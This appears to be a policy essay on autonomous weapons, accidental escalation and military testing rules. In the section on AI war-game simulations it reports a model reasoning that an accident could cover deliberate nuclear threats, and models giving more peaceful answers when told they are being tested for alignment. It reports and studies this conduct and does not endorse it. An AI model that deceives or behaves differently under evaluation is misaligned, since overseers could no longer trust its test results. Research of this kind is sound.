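On the night of September 9–10, 2025, about twenty Russian drones, many of them cheap decoys, entered Poland during an attack on Ukraine. Polish and Dutch fighters shot down up to four, the first time in the war that NATO aircraft had fired on Russian drones over the alliance's territory. Poland asked its allies for formal consultations, and NATO sent more aircraft to its eastern border. Russia said it had not planned to hit anything in Poland and offered to talk. Its ally Belarus said jamming had driven the drones off course. Trump suggested the incursion could have been a mistake, but Polish Prime Minister Donald Tusk insisted it was not.

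Even two allied governments did not agree on whether the incident was an accident. They had the drones' wreckage, radar data and several days to think, none of which is available to a commander whose ship is under attack.

Such incidents were still frequent in late 2026, and November was an especially busy month:

- **Lithuania.** NATO jets tried twice to shoot down a drone and failed both times, as Euronews' *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone* (2026) reported on November 11.
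- **Poland, November 20.** Three objects, probably two missiles and a drone, crossed the border overnight. The defense minister called this a Russian "provocation" (The Moscow Times' *Poland Condemns Russian 'Provocation' After 3 Airspace Violations* (2026)).
- **Poland, November 23.** Another Russian drone entered during an attack on western Ukraine. The military authorized a shootdown but held fire when the drone turned east (Vivdych (2026), in *Kh-101s, a helicopter, and drones*). The Polish command said that it had wanted to avoid endangering civilians (The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian drone breaches Polish airspace during attack on Ukraine* (2026)).
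- **Latvia and Estonia, November 27.** Both countries scrambled fighters. Latvia also launched an interceptor drone at an intruder near its eastern border, but the military did not say whose drone it was (Cole (2026), in *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets*).

The November 23 case is the most useful for thinking about autonomous weapons. A weapon following a simple rule, such as "shoot down any unidentified drone that crosses the border," would have fired. The drone was slow, so the Polish officers had time to watch it and reconsider. The Latvian case shows that an intruding drone may not belong to the obvious suspect. Estonia's alert that morning came after Russian officials had reported a Ukrainian drone attack on the neighboring Leningrad region, so some of the drones may well have been Ukrainian.

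Nearly all the evidence from these incidents concerns drones that were attacked or that intruded on another country's territory. None of the drones is known to have chosen a target and fired on a rival's forces. A country's restraint when a rival's drone strays over its border is weak evidence that it would show restraint if the drone had just sunk one of its patrol boats.

### War games with human players

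Researchers can use war games to repeat a crisis with one detail changed. Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, used them to test whether a country is more likely to retaliate for the loss of an aircraft if it had a crew. He recruited 28 people with military experience and divided them at random into seven teams, which played American planning staffs. In his scenario, the fictional country of Katunia shoots down an American reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of a US ally. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone. The other three learned that it was crewed and that all four people aboard had died. Each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

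None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended military strikes, while all three that lost a crew did. Members of the drone teams joked about sending Katunia a bill, and one team agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." An Army colonel on a team that had lost a crew said, "The gloves are off." Two of the three teams that lost a crew also wanted to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies, even though this could start more fighting.

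Seven games are too few to measure the size of the effect, but such a clean split is unlikely to be due to chance. If the type of aircraft made no difference, and three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes anyway, the probability that exactly those three would end up in the crewed group is 1/35, or about 3 percent, because there are 35 ways to choose three teams from seven.

Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American military officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average, they favored a milder response to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft. This was true even when the pilot had survived, so the officers were apparently not just reacting to a death.

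Still, several players on the drone teams worried that doing nothing would invite more attacks. One team planned to send fighters with future drone flights and threatened to use force if Katunia attacked again. Lin-Greenberg expects that repeated losses could exhaust a country's patience, and sooner if the country has few drones. In another game, he found that leaders may be more willing to shoot down a rival's drone because they expect little retaliation. In a talk summarized in Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, he said that drones would therefore make confrontations more frequent but usually less intense. If so, drones might not lower the total risk over a year.

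All the players were American, and they responded to a script rather than a live opponent. The games therefore cannot show whether Chinese or Russian officers would react the same way, a question that Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019) raises. The Predator was also remotely piloted, and Katunia had attacked it deliberately, so the players did not have to decide whether an autonomous weapon had malfunctioned.

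*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), an exploratory RAND report by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, examines how autonomous systems could affect conventional crises. In the report's war game, the speed of these systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also changed their systems' level of autonomy to show resolve, as a government might put its forces on alert. In real life this signal could easily fail, because a rival cannot see the settings.

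Wong and colleagues also concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, which fits Lin-Greenberg's results. An attacker may expect the United States to fight over a dead crew but not over a drone, so the restraint that keeps a drone incident small may also encourage more attacks. Wong and colleagues expect machines to be worse than people at interpreting deterrence signals, especially attempts to calm a crisis.

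One war game cannot show how often such escalation would happen. The players knew that nobody would die, and League and Dawson (2026) point out in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that games encourage players to act, whereas real leaders often prefer to wait. The RAND result is best understood as evidence that experienced people using fast autonomous systems can escalate without planning to.

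### Simulations with AI players

Several recent studies replaced the human players with large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. These games are much cheaper to run, so researchers can repeat them many times. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) is one of the most relevant studies because it deliberately included accidents. Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced an intended action and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Occasionally the program replaced the chosen action with a more aggressive one. The side that had the accident was told about it, but its opponent saw only the action.

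At least one accident occurred in 86 percent of the games. In three cases a model ended up launching an all-out nuclear war, and in two of them an accident had turned a lesser nuclear step into a full attack. Models also tried to take advantage of their accidents. In one game Claude reasoned that it could use an accident as cover for deliberate nuclear threats because its rival did not know about the accident. A human government might be just as tempted to let a rival believe a misfire was intentional if it thought the rival would back down.

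After one model threatened to use nuclear weapons or used them, the opposing model de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions available, which ranged from a minor one to complete surrender. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario.

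Other researchers doubt that the models themselves cause the escalation. League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, let AI players write their own moves in a border dispute between two nuclear powers. The players avoided war, even after the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. Then the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and it escalated to nuclear war. League and Dawson suspect that escalation may come from the goals that a game sets. They present this as a hypothesis to test, because they ran each version only a few times and their design also differed from Payne's in letting players write moves freely.

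Language models can give different answers to the same question. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios in many variations and collected about 380,000 responses. The researchers asked each question five times, with the options in random order, and all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the crisis questions. In the crisis scenarios, the share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for the Chinese model ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, also Chinese. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

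Small changes in a prompt's wording can also change a language model's answers about starting a war. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The average was about 21, but it fell to about 7 when he added a sentence saying that he was testing the models for alignment with human values. A military may therefore get a misleadingly peaceful result if its prompts make clear that the model is being tested.

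AI players are also an imperfect substitute for people. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), language models and human players agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions in a war game. The study used models that are now old, but it is one of the few direct comparisons.

These simulations are less relevant to autonomous weapons than they might seem, because the models play presidents and their advisers, while the software in a patrol drone recognizes targets and follows rules of engagement. The results matter more if militaries use language models to advise commanders during a crisis or to interpret vaguely worded orders. A model that answers the same question differently from one day to the next would then be hard for its own side to rely on and even harder for a rival to predict.

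### How often have accidents started wars?

Accidents have very rarely started wars, as far as historians can tell. The British military historian Michael Howard wrote in *The Causes of Wars* in the 1980s that he had yet to find an accidental war in the historical record. Governments usually go to war because they have decided to, and use an incident as an occasion or an excuse.

The Dogger Bank incident of 1904 was an accident that could have led to war but did not. A Russian fleet on its way to fight Japan passed through the North Sea at night, mistook British fishing boats for Japanese torpedo boats and opened fire. Russian ships also shot at each other. British fishermen died, the public was furious, and the Royal Navy prepared for action. But the two governments agreed to an international inquiry, and Russia paid compensation. They had time to reach an agreement because the Russian fleet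 moved slowly, and neither government wanted a war.

The Cuban Missile Crisis came closer to war. On October 27, 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without authorization from Moscow, killing the pilot. President Kennedy's advisers had expected to answer such an attack with an airstrike on the missile site. Kennedy held off, but said the United States should destroy the sites if more planes came under fire. The crisis ended the next day. If American forces had been under orders to respond automatically, the result could have been far worse.

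In both cases, people delayed a response that others expected. This history is reassuring about human leaders but less so about machines, because an autonomous weapon could remove that delay on one or both sides. Political leaders would still decide whether to go on fighting afterward, so the history remains somewhat reassuring. The most likely bad outcome is probably a short exchange of fire that leaves two governments with casualties and a harder decision about whether to continue, rather than a war started by machines alone.

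The recent drone incidents add little statistical evidence. None of the four (the Russian drone over Turkey in 2015, the Global Hawk, the MQ-9 and the September 2025 incursion into Poland) led to fighting between the states involved. But if each had carried a 30 percent chance of doing so, there would still have been about a 24 percent chance (0.7^4) that all four ended peacefully. The danger per incident could therefore be very small or fairly large. Famous cases may also be unrepresentative, since nobody outside the militaries involved hears about most close encounters.

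The evidence on nuclear weapons is even thinner. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* concludes that it is too early to assess empirically how AI affects the danger of nuclear war. Conventional weapons have a longer record, but the deadliest accidents with automated air defenses hit friends or civilians. The situation that matters most here is one in which an autonomous weapon kills members of a rival's armed forces during a crisis, and their government has only minutes to decide what it meant. Lin-Greenberg's results give reason to expect much less restraint in that situation than after the loss of a drone. They also suggest that rules keeping autonomous weapons away from crewed ships and aircraft would do more to prevent escalation than rules protecting drones from each other.

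## How much can testing prove before a weapon is fielded?

Militaries have little evidence from real encounters about how autonomous weapons behave near a rival's forces, so they have to rely on tests. Good tests find many faults before a weapon is fielded, but they are much less useful for proving that the remaining faults are rare. A military that fears falling behind may also not wait for the results.

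The Defense Science Board (2024) distinguishes developmental testing, which checks whether a system meets its design requirements, from operational testing, which checks whether it works for the forces that will use it. Both matter because the requirements may be bad. For example, the hypothetical patrol drone described earlier is required to fire on armed craft that ignore two warnings, and it could meet that requirement and still sink a drifting boat.

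### From software checks to the first units

A military can start by checking the drone's software against its specification. In formal verification, engineers prove mathematically that a program always obeys a given rule. In one technique, model checking, a computer examines every state that a simplified model of the software can reach. Engineers might use it to prove that the drone never fires before giving two warnings, which no number of trials could establish as firmly.

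But according to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), formal verification becomes resource-intensive for large systems and may not suit complex interactions with the physical world. The proof about warnings would still hold if the drone's camera mistook a fishing boat's crane for a gun, because the proof assumes the label "armed craft" is correct.

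Engineers can also look for bad rules on paper. In one kind of hazard analysis, they list the commands each person or computer can give, then ask what would happen if a command came too early, too late or not at all. The Department of Defense guidebook describes a team that did this for an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network, a type of machine-learning program. Although the aircraft had already gone through the mandatory safety reviews, the team found another 50 safety-critical issues, including unclear handoffs between the human and the software. The findings led to 49 changes in the flight-test procedures.

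Simulation lets testers run far more encounters than they could at sea, including dangerous ones, but they still cannot try every combination of weather, terrain, bystanders and enemy actions. There are billions or trillions of these combinations, by the guidebook's estimate. At a million simulated encounters a day, testing a trillion would take about 2,700 years.

Testers cannot try every combination of conditions, so they choose a sample. Suppose that 20 conditions matter and each has four settings, such as four levels of visibility. There are 4^20, or about 1.1 trillion, combinations, but a few dozen well-chosen runs can include every possible pair of settings at least once. These runs find failures that need only two conditions, such as low sun and a white hull, but may miss a failure that also needs a particular wave height. More runs will not correct for a simulator that depicts glare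 badly.

Trials on an instrumented range catch problems with real sensors, engines and radios, and record what the sensors and software did. Testers can run the same encounter on the range and in simulation to see whether the results agree. To save money, they can first put the software in a stand-in, from a foam hobby aircraft to the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter. They can also fly a real drone while feeding it data about simulated boats, which it can "attack" safely. But range trials are slow and expensive, and a range usually has fewer surprises than a crowded strait.

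A human team playing the enemy can try tricks that the weapon's designers did not think of, although it may guess wrong about what a real adversary would do. To prevent accidental clashes, the team should also play a rival who does not want to fight, because trying only to defeat the weapon reveals little about whether it holds its fire when it should. Team members could let a boat drift without power, act as if they had not heard a warning, or steer a drone toward the weapon as a curious operator might.

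In a staged release, the military gives the weapon to a few units before many, so that fewer weapons share any hidden software flaw. The Pentagon guidebook recommends a similar practice called post-acceptance testing, in which testers keep monitoring a system and trying to make it fail after the military has accepted it. It recommends this because complete testing beforehand is often impossible and many of the most serious failures are very rare.

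Staged release is difficult in contested areas. Drones that start in quiet home waters will not meet the rival's forces, but if they start in the disputed strait, their first serious mistake may cause an international incident. The navy could instead send them to the strait unarmed and record each time they would have fired. The rival's crews might behave differently around an unarmed drone, but the navy would at least see how its software interprets real boats.

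### What a clean record proves

If a drone completes 300 independent trials without firing by mistake, its true rate of mistaken shots could still be almost 1 percent.

The reasoning is simple. If the drone misfires with probability *p* in each trial, the chance of *n* trials without a misfire is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians look for the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large

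If a weapon has no failures in 300 independent trials, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/300, or 1 percent. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who might conclude that an operation is safe because they have not yet had a disaster with it.

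"95 percent confidence" means that if the true rate were 1 percent or higher, a clean run of 300 would happen at most about 5 percent of the time. The chance that the rate is below 1 percent also depends on what the testers had reason to believe beforehand, so it may not be 95 percent.

To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the figure in the earlier example, testers need about 30,000 clean trials, which takes more than eight years at ten live trials a day. If one misfire occurs during the trials, the number needed rises to about 47,000. Experience in service is not much faster. If the whole fleet meets a rival's drones 5,000 times a year, the navy needs six years without a mistaken shot.

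A drone that only just meets the standard will almost certainly fail this test, so the manufacturer has to build a much better one.

| True rate of mistaken shots | Chance of 30,000 trials without one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 30,000 | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 74% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 97% |

Testers can run fewer trials by combining new results with earlier evidence, using the Bayesian statistics that the Department of Defense guidebook recommends. A long clean record with a similar drone could count as evidence for the new one. But that evidence is useful only to the extent that the two drones are alike, and a rival government has little reason to accept that they are.

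### When the bound no longer applies

The rule requires independent trials with a constant probability of failure, as O'Reilly's *Case Summary* states for the textbook version. Weapons tests can easily violate both conditions.

Imagine that the drone passes 30,000 trials in clear weather, where its true rate of mistaken shots is 1 in 100,000. Patchy fog raises the rate to 1 in 100, but nobody tested it in fog. In the disputed strait, 2 percent of encounters happen in fog. The overall rate there is

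0.98 × 0.00001 + 0.02 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00021

or about 2 in 10,000. This is roughly 20 times the rate in the trials and twice the limit that they seemed to prove. With 5,000 encounters a year, the navy should expect about one mistaken shot a year.

Simulation makes the trials quick but may also make them less independent. If the simulator draws fog incorrectly, all 30,000 runs contain the same mistake. The bound then applies to the drone's behavior in the simulator, and only range trials or real patrols can show whether the drone behaves similarly at sea.

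Commanders also use weapons in ways that testers did not expect. Engineers designed the GBU-12, an American laser-guided bomb, for fixed targets such as buildings, but crews later found ways to hit moving vehicles with it. A navy that moves an autonomous drone from open ocean to a strait full of fishing boats relies on the software, rather than a crew, to adjust, and earlier test results may be of little use in predicting how the drone will perform there.

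An enemy who adapts causes a different problem, because the probability of failure is no longer constant. Suppose a certain pattern of lights makes the drone misread a boat, and the pattern would appear by chance once in a million encounters. Testers would probably never see it, but a rival who discovered it could use it every time. The rival might find the pattern in peacetime by sending boats toward the drones and watching how they react. The rival would usually want the drone to ignore a real threat, but it might also want to provoke a shot that made the other side look reckless.

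Testers can search for weaknesses before an enemy exploits them. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) required some military AI tests to include evasion (fooling a system with misleading inputs) and data poisoning (corrupting the data it learns from). Developers can try to fix any weaknesses the testers find. If the testers find none, they know only that their own attacks failed, and they still cannot quantify what a determined enemy will find.

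### Updates and software that learns

Test results apply only to the version of the software that was tested. Repeating all 30,000 trials for a new version every month would take 360,000 trials a year. Testers usually rely instead on regression tests, which repeat old tests to check whether an update has broken something that used to work. These tests are good at catching old faults that return, but they can miss new kinds of failure.

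If developers keep critical software separate from the rest, they can reasonably argue that their earlier test results for the firing rules still apply after an update that changes only the map display. This argument is much weaker when they retrain a machine-learning model, because retraining may change its behavior in situations they never meant to affect. Even training twice on the same data can produce different models.

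The Department of Defense manual addressed part of this problem. It instructed testers to withhold a separate set of test data from developers, so they could not adjust a model to fit the test, and to include unfamiliar examples. Program managers had to decide in advance which changes would require more testing after fielding. Testers also had to support ways to return a fielded system to an earlier version and help detect "data drift," which happens when the world stops resembling the data a model learned from.

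However, the December 2024 version of the manual did not cover reinforcement learning or generative AI, because test procedures for them were not mature. Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error and is a common way to teach AI to play games. Generative AI includes the language models that might one day interpret vague orders for a weapon. The manual therefore left out some of the methods that could produce the least predictable behavior.

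Software that keeps learning after deployment is even harder to test. The 2025 guidebook describes such systems as not yet widespread and calls their test results a "snapshot." In its example, a vehicle gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces, which could keep it off brown ground that it could cross. Similarly, a patrol drone might learn from thousands of harmless encounters and lose the ability to recognize a rare but important one. Two drones that started with identical software could also end up behaving differently.

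A cautious military could turn off its drones' learning before each patrol, retrain the software at base and test it again. The drones would then adapt more slowly than an enemy's. That is a real disadvantage in wartime but a much smaller one on a peacetime patrol, where predictable behavior usually matters more than fast adaptation.

### American testing in 2025 and 2026

In early 2025, the Pentagon's own testers said they lacked the facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate major weapons against new technologies such as AI (Bertuca, 2025, *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare*). In a March 2025 report for CNAS, Josh Wallin wrote that a technical score, such as the share of images a model labels correctly, may not predict how well the whole weapon performs in operations. He recommended faster, repeated testing and suggested that safety rules for tests could be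 different when nobody is aboard.

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to judge independently whether weapons work. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the office to reorganize. Its civilian positions fell from 126 to 30, and the number of programs it oversees fell from 265 to 173, according to a letter to Hegseth from two Democratic members of Congress, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). The letter cites an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress.

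In that audit, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the remaining staff told auditors that they had more programs to oversee, some in fields they did not know well. They also worried that the armed services could use a fast acquisition route to avoid some tests. As of February 2026, the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 efforts on that route. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reported that one of the gaps in expertise was electronic warfare. That gap matters for autonomous weapons in particular, because jamming is a main reason for building them.

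These figures cover all kinds of weapons, so they do not show how well the Pentagon tests autonomous ones. Some programs left the list for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation or completed testing. GAO found a higher risk of hidden defects but no confirmed case. The Pentagon expected the changes to save more than $300 million a year. Still, a small staff with gaps in its expertise is less likely to notice a rare failure or an unrealistic test.

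Better testing methods are available. In December 2025, GAO urged the Pentagon to involve testers in planning from the start, test repeatedly, use digital replicas of weapons and keep asking users for feedback. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of the 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. By August 2026 it had addressed none of the recommendations, according to the letter to Hegseth.

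### The race to cut testing

Even a government that wants careful tests may shorten them if it thinks a rival will field its weapons first, and the rival may be thinking the same thing. In their 2021 paper for CNAS, Horowitz and Scharre call the result a "race to the bottom" on safety. Each side fields unready weapons because it fears that the other will, so each ends up facing the unready weapons it feared.

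A simple game shows when this should happen. The payoffs below are invented, and higher numbers are better for country A.

| | B tests fully | B fields early |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | 3 | 0 |
| **A fields early** | 2 | 1 |

B faces the same payoffs. Both countries do best if both test fully, but A does not want to be the only one that waits. If A thinks that B will test fully with probability *q*, then full testing is worth 3*q* to A and early fielding is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*). Full testing is better only if *q* is more than one half. Two countries that would both prefer to test may therefore rush because they do not trust each other, and good information about each other's testing could stop them.

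If fielding first gives a large military advantage, the 2 in the table becomes a 4. A then does better by fielding early whatever B does. B reasons the same way, and both end up with 1 instead of 3. Reassurance no longer helps, because each would take advantage of a rival that waited.

Peacetime patrols probably resemble the original game more, since a few months' delay does little harm and an accident could be very serious. The balance changes as war approaches. Horowitz and Scharre note that the pressure to rush has been greatest just before and during wars, and suggest that it may have sped up the introduction of poison gas in the First World War. Rushing can also hurt the side that does it. In the Second World War, Germany took money from proven technologies to develop jet engines, ballistic missiles and helicopters, none of which matured until after the war.

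Militaries' interest in weapons that work protects their own side better than it protects a rival. A commander who is losing a war may consider a drone good enough if it attacks every real target but occasionally attacks a fishing boat too.

American policy now uses the language of a race. In a January 2026 memo on military AI, Hegseth wrote that "speed wins," and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment," as quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. He also listed test and evaluation among the barriers that the Pentagon was "blowing up," according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. But the policy covers much more than weapons, and the official purpose of the earlier cuts to the testing office was to remove redundant work. So there is good evidence that American leaders now put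 speed ahead of testing, but less evidence that fear of a rival's untested weapons caused the change.

### Sharing test methods with a rival

One of the four ways to slow the race that Horowitz and Scharre discuss is for a government to commit publicly to strict testing. This costs little and gives officials who want more tests something to cite internally. But a rival is more likely to believe the commitment if the government also pays for testers and test ranges, and the recent American cuts make it harder for the United States to argue that such a commitment is credible.

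A government could also publish its test procedures without revealing what its weapons can do. The United States already does something similar with legal reviews of new weapons, encouraging other countries to conduct them while keeping its own private. But it has become less open about test results. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported that by July 31, 2026, the Pentagon's testing office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website, which prompted the letter from Congress. Secrecy can keep an enemy from learning about a weapon's faults, but it also leaves a rival with less evidence that the Americans follow their published procedures.

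Common standards would give countries a shared idea of what counts as a good test. Testers might, for instance, be asked to report how many independent trials they ran and in what conditions, so that nobody could present 300 clear-weather trials as proof of safety in fog. Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge that nobody could enforce such standards or check that a country was meeting them, but think the standards could still help like-minded states promote responsible practice.

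The remaining proposal, modeled on the 1975 Apollo-Soyuz mission in which American and Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit, is for civilian scientists from rival countries to work together on AI safety. Their research would not involve weapons, but much of what makes civilian AI reliable would also make military AI reliable.

The main objection to sharing test methods is that if a rival learns to test better, its weapons will work better, including in a war against the country that helped it. Horowitz and Scharre suggest sharing only general information about procedures, which reduces this problem but probably also the benefit. They leave open whether an adversary's unreliable weapons are more dangerous than its reliable ones.

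A rival's drone that fires when it should not endangers both sides in peacetime, while one that misses its intended target mostly harms its owner. Countries could therefore share tests of whether a weapon holds its fire in situations such as a drifting boat, a lost radio link or a ceasefire, and keep their accuracy tests secret. The shared tests could still reveal something about accuracy, because software that is better at recognizing a fishing boat may also be better at recognizing a warship.

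A rival might also deploy more drones if they were safer. If better tests halve the rate of mistaken shots per patrol and the rival then doubles its patrols, the expected number of mistaken shots stays the same. A government that expects a deliberate war soon would have good reason to keep its test methods secret, while one that mainly fears an accident has more to gain from sharing them so that its rival's drones fire by mistake less often.

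## What must a weapon pass before a military may field it?

After a weapon has been tested, someone still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable before it enters service. The most detailed public rules for that decision are in the US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). President Trump ordered an update in June 2026, but no new version seems to have become public by early December.

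### What the directive requires

The directive aims to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended engagements. Its glossary defines failure broadly, to include coding errors, jamming, enemy decoys, operator mistakes and unexpected situations. It defines "minimize" as reducing the risk to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission, and explicitly rules out reading the word as a requirement to eliminate the risk by never firing. The directive gives no number for what is acceptable.

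If a drone correctly follows its orders and sinks a rival's boat, the directive does not count that as an unintended engagement, even if the sinking starts a crisis. The directive therefore addresses accidental escalation but does little about inadvertent escalation. The criteria that senior officials must check do not include how a rival might interpret the weapon's actions.

The central requirement is that a weapon's design let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The directive does not define this phrase. According to Just Security, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances. Judgment is a weaker requirement than control. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) quotes Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who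 explains that a person can exercise judgment by assessing the area and deciding to launch the weapon, which may then operate on its own. A weapon like the Harpy could meet this standard.

The directive also requires testers to show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. They must look for emergent behavior, which nobody designed and which arises when parts of the system interact. After a software change, they must check that critical safety features still work. These rules apply however the military buys the weapon, including through a fast acquisition route. However, the directive requires only "sufficient confidence" and sets no maximum failure rate. It assigns the Pentagon's research chief to oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, so such numbers may exist in another document. Even with a set limit, live trials alone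 could rarely prove that a weapon's failure rate is very low.

The weapon must also complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from an operator before continuing. A drone that has lost its radio link cannot get that input, so it must break off.

Operators need clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, also call for the ability to deactivate a weapon that behaves in unintended ways. But the directive does not require a constant link to the weapon, and it permits autonomous weapons that nobody monitors.

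Designers must protect the weapon against tampering and hacking, and the protection should be stronger the more harm an intruder could cause. The controls must show trained operators what they have to do and what the machine will do by itself. The people responsible must also be able to examine the data and technology behind the machine's conclusions, a standard that the icons on Patriot's screens in 2003 would meet poorly.

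Finally, the armed services must certify that operators are ready to use the weapon and periodically review their training. Operators should understand the weapon's limits, including what happens when an enemy interferes with it. This is a sensible lesson from the Patriot accidents, but the directive leaves the content of the training to each service.

### Two reviews and who signs

Most autonomous weapons need two senior reviews, though a few categories are exempt. Three officials must approve the weapon before formal development, when the program moves from early design to building the actual product. Three must approve it again before fielding. Any of these officials can block the weapon by refusing to sign.

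| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| **Who signs** | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| **Human judgment** | The design makes it possible | Demonstrations with the weapon, its controls and its training show that it works |
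| **Testing** | Adequate plans exist | Tests have assessed performance in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| **Risk to others** | The design and planned use account for risks to non-targets | Safety and security measures are in place, and someone will monitor changes in how and where the weapon operates |
| **Law** | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

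Reviewing a weapon before development is useful because some faults are expensive to fix later. If a drone cannot show its operator why it selected a target, engineers may have to redesign much of its software. Before fielding, reviewers can then check whether the finished drone does what its designers promised.

An approval covers only the weapon and uses that the officials considered. The weapon needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. Moving a patrol drone from the open ocean to a strait full of fishing boats should count as a substantial change. Whether retraining its recognition software counts is less clear. Enemies in Ukraine adapt constantly, so a strict reading could send the same weapon back for review very often.

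The definition of fielding leaves a gap because it covers operational use by any route, including some prototypes, but not tests, exercises or experiments. A navy could apparently take an armed prototype to an exercise near disputed waters without the second review. The rival's sailors would face the same drone as in operational use, and might not know it was there for an exercise.

### Weapons that skip the review

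The directive exempts four categories of weapons from senior review, though other testing and acquisition rules still apply to them:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people in them, or crewed ships and vehicles, against sudden or massed attacks, and that target only materiel, meaning equipment rather than people
- operator-supervised weapons that target materiel to defend uncrewed craft on operations
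- autonomous weapons that use nonlethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel

The second category fits the automatic modes of Aegis and Patriot. The category makes sense because incoming missiles leave little time for approval and a defender usually has good reason to shoot at them. But the Patriot errors of 2003 showed that being defensive does not make these weapons safe.

The exemption for defending uncrewed craft matters most in contested areas. For example, an American drone boat might carry a gun that can choose targets by itself while an operator watches over a radio link. If the gun is there to protect the drone boat, the navy may not need the senior review, even if the boat patrols close to Chinese vessels. The exemption covers "materiel" targets, but the directive leaves the definition of that word to a separate Pentagon dictionary, and its own text does not settle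 whether a boat with sailors aboard counts. A mistake about that could lead the gun to fire on a crewed boat and kill the sailors.

The directive also does not apply to unarmed platforms, mines or cyber weapons. An unarmed surveillance drone could still collide with a rival's aircraft or make a maneuver that looks like the start of an attack.

Even when a weapon needs the review, any of the officials who sign the approvals can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive it in a case of "urgent military need." This is reasonable in wartime, when soldiers may die because of a delay. However, a military is most likely to claim urgent need during a crisis, when a badly tested weapon could do the most political damage.

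Basumallik and colleagues describe three reporting requirements that Congress recently imposed on the Pentagon. The Pentagon must notify the defense committees within 30 days of a waiver, in an unclassified document that names the weapon, gives the reasons and estimates how long the waiver will last. It can add a classified annex. It must also brief the committees within 30 days of changing the directive, and report annually through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. None of these rules requires the Pentagon to inform the public or foreign governments.

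### From 2012 to 2023

The 2023 edition kept most of the original policy. Michael Horowitz, coauthor of the 2021 CNAS paper, then ran the Pentagon office that receives requests for senior review. According to Breaking Defense, he told reporters that the changes were "relatively minor clarifications and refinements" and that department rules required a decision on the directive after ten years anyway. He also said that the directive did not prohibit developing any particular weapon and did not cover early scientific and technical research.

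The signatories changed because the Pentagon had split its old acquisition office in two. The new edition also created a working group to support the reviewers and to advise the services on whether a weapon needs approval. It added the AI principles, which the Pentagon had adopted in 2020, and the exemption for supervised weapons that defend uncrewed craft. In the 2012 definition, which FAS quotes, an autonomous weapon attacks without further intervention by "a human operator." The 2023 edition omits the word "human." The omission probably matters little for now, but could matter more if militaries assign software to supervise other software.

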